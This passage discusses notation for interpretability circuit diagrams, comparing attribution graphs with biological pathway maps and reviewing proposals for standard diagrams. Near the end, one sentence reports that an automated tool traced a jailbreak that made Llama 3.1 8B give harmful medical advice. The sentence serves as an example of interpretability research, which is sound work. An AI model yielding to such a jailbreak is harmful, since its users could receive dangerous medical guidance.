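Tiger and colleagues used separate symbols for "no effect" (0) and "not known" (?) in rxncon. A missing arrow in a circuit diagram can mean either. A researcher may have tested the connection and found no effect, or the pruning program may have removed it. The influence may also run through attention patterns, or through an error node that nobody can trace further back.

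An explanation of a model's behavior may involve features that aren't active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that turn off when a question is about a familiar person. This helps explain why the model answers, but attribution graphs normally show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin".

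The tests of the Dallas circuit include two clear cases of "no effect":

| Suppressed group | Texas | say a capital | say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Weaker | 0 | Weaker |
| capital | 0 | Weaker | Weaker |

The zeros are evidence that the two routes are separate, but the published diagram can show them only as missing arrows. An untested feature would get a question mark.

A zero should be interpreted more carefully in a network than in rxncon. The original finding was that the features were "largely" unchanged, so the table should include a threshold for what counts as a change. Suppressing a mechanism that normally contributes to the output may also leave the output unchanged if other mechanisms do the same job in parallel.

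### Where a circuit ends

Unlike a biological pathway, a circuit has a natural start and end, the prompt and the next token, but researchers must still decide what to keep in between. Ameisen and colleagues varied the pruning threshold for one prompt. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 95% of the influence on the answer left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. They call their default thresholds arbitrary. The number of genes included in MAP kinase signalling differed by a similar factor between KEGG and WikiPathways.

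The published diagrams leave out even more, often dropping features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem" features in a graph of addition. This is reasonable in an explanatory figure, but the reader can't tell that the model needs those features, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. A caption could give the pruning threshold, the share of the behaviour explained and the kinds of features left out. This would add only a line or two, and unlike a biologist, the researcher can calculate the numbers exactly for the replacement model.

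### One prompt or many

Biologists colour a fixed map to compare healthy and diseased cells. Ameisen and colleagues similarly show the results of each suppression on one unchanging diagram, with every feature group's activity as a fraction of its original level. The same layout could show the Dallas and Oakland prompts side by side, with the state features in the same place. The map would have to show groups, because the individual features change from prompt to prompt. As on a gene expression map, a brightly coloured group could mislead, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

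An attribution graph is a context-specific network, and merging several graphs brings the same danger as pooling interactions from different tissues. Imagine one prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and another that asks for the largest city in the state whose capital is Austin:

```
Prompt 1   Dallas → Texas → say Austin
Prompt 2   Austin → Texas → say Houston
Pooled     Dallas → Texas → say Houston
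```

The last path appears in neither graph. If the stored graph listed the prompts each arrow came from, software could check that all the arrows in a path share at least one prompt before showing the path.

Researchers still want pooled graphs, and in their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest automating the merging of graphs as future work. *Risk and Refusal* merges the graphs for the tokens of each response, then aligns the concepts across each model's responses. It describes the result as showing which concepts recur, "not causal mechanisms". The same caveat suits any pooled graph that nobody has tested by intervention.

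Ameisen and colleagues tried to make general maps from the connection weights. To remove meaningless connections, they scaled each weight by how strongly the two features tend to be active together. A weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes zero. This scaling made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it also hides inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so their connection also scores zero.

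Restricting the map's subject worked better. The researchers took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the connections in the resulting map made sense. Curators who limit each disease map to one biological process take the same approach.

### Proposals for standard diagrams

Existing proposals mostly concern a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations. In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) complains that the field has no standard way to draw architectures and introduces a graphical language for them. The diagrams show how the arrangement of the data changes at each step, precisely enough to correspond closely to program code. Despite the name, they show a network's design rather than what it learned.

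*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) uses a notation from physics that comes closer to learned circuits. Each shape represents an array of numbers, with one line per dimension. Joining two lines means multiplying the arrays and summing along the shared dimension. Taylor uses the notation to draw an induction head, the kind of attention mechanism that finds "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The notation represents the mathematics exactly but has no symbols for evidence or unknowns.

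Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025) provide the most evidence in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*, which is also about architecture. They interviewed 12 people who read research papers on neural networks. Ten commented on the lack of a standard visual language, and five asked outright for guidelines. Marshall and colleagues then wrote 12 guidelines, such as including the system's input and output and not using colour only for decoration.

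Ten researchers tried the guidelines, and seven revised a diagram of their own. In 28 comparisons, other participants preferred the revised version 14 times and the original 10 times, with no preference in the other four. The difference was not statistically significant, and Marshall and colleagues estimate that a convincing test would need about 230 clear preferences. People may also prefer a diagram without understanding it better.

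They also checked 119 diagrams from a 2017 conference on language processing. Papers whose diagrams followed at least 10 of the 12 guidelines tended to have more citations. Careful authors may both draw better diagrams and write better papers, so this doesn't show that the guidelines attract readers.

One of the guidelines was to use only one type of arrow for information flow. Fourteen of the 30 most cited papers broke it, often to separate different kinds of data or levels of detail, and Marshall and colleagues dropped it from their final list of nine. SBGN's rule allows several types of arrow as long as each has one meaning, so this finding doesn't count against it. Those fourteen papers may even have been following SBGN's rule.

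No published study appears to have applied SBGN-like rules to learned circuits or tested whether they help readers.

### The case against borrowing

A standard notation for neural network circuits could come too early. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", and researchers still disagree about whether the nodes should be features or neurons. SBGN appeared in 2009, almost 70 years after biochemists had worked out glycolysis. Marshall and colleagues considered a standard language for architecture diagrams, and listed among its drawbacks that it might not suit new approaches and would need constant maintenance. A set of symbols for transcoder features could be out of date within a year or two.

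This is a good argument against fixing symbols for the nodes, but a much weaker one against distinguishing weights, contributions and confirmed effects, because all three exist whether the nodes are features or neurons. SBGN's developers faced a milder version of the problem and postponed disputed symbols to later levels.

The comparison with biology could also mislead. Someone used to pathway maps may take a box labelled "Texas" for something like a protein, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Formal symbols could also make a rough grouping look more exact than it is. For example, when a diagram in Marshall's interviews showed an array as four circles, one participant insisted, "If you have four, it means you have four", while several others thought the number was arbitrary.

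The conventions for marking estimates and unknowns should have the opposite effect, since a diagram full of Cs and question marks looks unfinished. Readers might ignore the marks, though, and only a test could show whether they do. Avoiding SBGN's shapes would also be safer, because a biologist would expect a rounded rectangle to represent a molecule.

Finally, programs may read most of the graphs. If people rarely see them, there is little reason to spend years agreeing on how to draw them. Patel and colleagues had a program annotate 1,000 graphs and looked at only ten themselves. ADAG, a program by Arora and colleagues, found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training) that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice.

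Programs need consistent data at least as much as people do. A program that searches thousands of graphs for inhibition will confuse weights with experimental results unless the files distinguish them, whereas a person can often guess from the text which one an arrow stands for. Patel's program was also meant to flag interesting graphs for people to review, so someone still had to read the last ten graphs.
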